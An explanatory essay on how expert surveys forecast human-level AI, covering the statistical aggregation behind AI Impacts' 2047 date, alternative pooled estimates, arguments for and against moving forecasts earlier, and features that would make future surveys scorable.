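AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calculated its 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 1,714 responses. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years away. Others estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing the probability of HLMI by every future year, and then averaged the curves year by year. The average curve crosses 50% in 2047.

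Averaging the years directly would not work, because a few people typed enormous numbers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, and the mean answer for a 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was about 457,000 years.

The curves fitted to each person's answers were gamma distributions, which have two adjustable numbers and so can match any two of a person's points but usually not all three. The software picked the curve that minimized the sum of squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities. This method gives a gap of five percentage points the same weight near 99% as near 50%, although it changes the odds far more near 99%. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the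 combined result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose three people's curves are at 5%, 30% and 100% in some year. The mean is 45% and the median is 30%, so a minority who are certain can move the mean far from the median. In the survey, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so the median makes the group look more confident about the timing.

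A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. This gives extreme answers more weight. If one person says 10% and another changes their answer from 1% to 0.1%, the mean probability only falls from 5.5% to about 5%, while the third method's estimate falls from 3.2% to 1%. But the method doesn't work if anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

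The organisers also had to decide which answers to combine. Adamczewski treats HLMI and the full automation of labour as two wordings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight.

| Question | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

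(Grace and colleagues' own 50% date for full automation is 2116.) The same survey can therefore give a headline date of 2047 or 2073. Pooling explains most of why the middle date is later, but the pooled 80% date is earlier than both of the dates above it because of the use of the median. Adamczewski has moderate confidence in the pooling and "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

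He is more confident that a summary should show how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance of automating everything by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%, but the published graphs showed only a narrow band for the statistical uncertainty in the average. Six of the seven academic papers he found that quoted either date from the 2023 survey gave only the date for HLMI, the earlier of the two.

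### Reasons to expect it sooner

One argument for moving these dates earlier is that the groups that supply them, machine learning researchers and LEAP's experts, recently made forecasts about advanced mathematics and programming that were years too late. Those topics are much closer to what LEAP means by AGI than hydrogen prices or driverless taxis are. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic over the same period. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

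The surveys are also old by the standards of the field. The HLMI forecast was made in 2023, and LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, before AI settled hundreds of open mathematical problems. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, with the markets and models now centred on the 2030s. Anyone who can tell that the next survey will give an earlier date should already be using that date.

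Trends in software also suggest that AGI could arrive sooner than LEAP's experts expect. At the four- to tenfold yearly growth that Murphy and colleagues thought likely, the length of the tasks AI can complete would rise from about three hours in May 2026 to a full working year of 2,000 hours between early 2029 and early 2031. The experts put AGI about twenty years after that. They may be right, because software is one occupation among many and the trend may slow, but twenty years is a long time for AI to take to learn the remaining office jobs.

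Finally, AI may speed up its own development. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. If they are right, any forecast that extends the past pace of progress will give too late a date. However, theirs is the forecast of a small team with its own model, not a survey.

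### Reasons to leave the dates alone

The recent misses on FrontierMath, programming problems, software tasks and the Millennium Prize all happened because language models learned to reason better than people expected, so these misses may amount to one surprise rather than four. Similarly, the agreement between surveys, markets and models is weaker evidence than Sarma and colleagues suggest, because the people behind all three read the same news.

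Forecasters may also have learned from their errors already. Todd writes that he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. Moving his newer forecasts earlier to offset the errors in his older ones would correct for those errors twice. The panel as a whole, though, was still too cautious about software tasks in the spring of 2026.

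Forecasts of adoption, by contrast, have mostly been too early. The World Economic Forum's forecast for connected clothes was, and LEAP's forecast for driverless taxis probably is too. This is a strong reason not to move forecasts about jobs or economic growth earlier, but only a weak one for forecasts of AGI as LEAP defines it, because that AGI has to be on sale at a tolerable price but needn't be widely used.

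The most serious objection is that nobody has shown that accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over twenty. Neither the 2022 tournament nor AI Digest's survey found a link between people's short-range accuracy and their long-range views. A group's short-range errors therefore can't simply be subtracted from its long-range forecast, and these results give no more reason to trust people who predict late dates than those who predict early ones.

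### One date and four corrections

The HLMI date shows what goes wrong when somebody tries. In 2023 the median was 24 years away. A simple correction would take an earlier forecast that has been tested, divide the actual waiting time by the predicted one, and multiply the 24 years by the result. Four milestones from AI Impacts' surveys give these answers:

| Milestone | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | "Corrected" HLMI date |
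| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solve a Millennium-type problem | 29 years | 1.75 years | 0.06 | 2025 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 years | About 9 years | 0.26 | 2030 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 10 years | About 10 years | 1 | 2047 |
| Fold laundry like shop staff | 5.5 years | Over 10 years | At least 1.9 | 2069 or later |

The first answer has already failed. Averaging the ratios wouldn't help, because the average would depend on how many mathematics and robot questions the organisers happened to include. It would also treat a median date as if the event were certain to happen by then.

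HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it can't arrive before they can do the last one. The theorem forecast was far too late, but that is very weak evidence of when a robot will be able to handle a pile of laundry, and the laundry forecast was too early.

LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so the errors about mathematics and software are more relevant to it. Those errors are a good reason to put more probability on the near future than the experts did. Their overall chance of 20% by 2039 looks low, given how cautious their recent forecasts on those subjects were. But the record doesn't show whether 30% or 60% would be better, and it gives hardly any reason to change the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. AI Impacts' *FAQ* calls the forecasts in its own survey "rough estimates" that are often a better reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the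 exact numbers.

### Surveys that could be scored

Several current surveys already have features that would make the next review easier, though none seems to have all of them.

The simplest way to make surveys about human-level AI easier to check is to ask near-term questions alongside distant ones. LEAP asked about AGI and also about software tasks at the end of 2026, so part of the survey can be scored within months. All the forecasts in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) were about outcomes by the end of 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model while that survey was open, so the organisers could also compare answers from before and after the announcement. Testing whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range forecasts will require many more questions than the 38 in the 2022 tournament, and they should cover robots and adoption as well as benchmarks.

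Organisers can also use both question forms, as AI Impacts does, keeping each person on the same form throughout. AI Impacts also has test respondents think aloud as they answer, which can reveal unclear wording before the survey goes out. In its AGI question, LEAP asks first whether the event will happen and then when, so people who doubt that it ever will still count, whereas the World Economic Forum dropped them from its dates. LEAP could also give half of its panel a fixed year, such as 2035, and ask for the probability.

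AI Impacts leaves whoever scores its forecasts to decide whether a milestone has been met. LEAP's approach of having its panel decide is better, but the panelists will be judging their own forecasts, and the project is only certain to run for about three years. Settling a question about 2050 will require someone to keep the panel going or appoint a successor.

Using a panel can also make it unclear what is being forecast. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a question about AI progress by 2030. LEAP asked what percentage of panelists would choose the description "rapid", but reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone sure that 2030 would be a borderline case might answer 30%, while seeing almost no chance that most of the panel would choose "rapid". LEAP corrected its wording, but defended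 using questions it could score and said its main findings were unaffected. The AGI question avoids the problem because it asks for the probability of a majority.

Surveying the same people again helps show whether a shift in forecasts comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. AI Impacts repeats its questions but mostly reaches new people. LEAP matched responses from 264 experts and superforecasters over nine months on its question about AI's importance by 2040. The averages rose slightly, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that 15% of people had raised their forecasts by more than a point and 11% had lowered them by more than a point. Two separate samples would have shown only the rise in the averages.

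Publishing individual answers, with code numbers in place of names if necessary, lets outsiders check all this. Adamczewski could reanalyze the 2023 survey because he had every response, and he released the data with his code. The earlier analysis required someone to run a set of files by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future surveys.

When the 2023 survey's five-year forecasts fall due at the end of 2028, researchers could use the same data to test whether respondents with early or late HLMI dates forecast more accurately. Each person forecast only a few tasks, so individual scores will be mostly noise, but researchers could still compare the two groups' overall scores.
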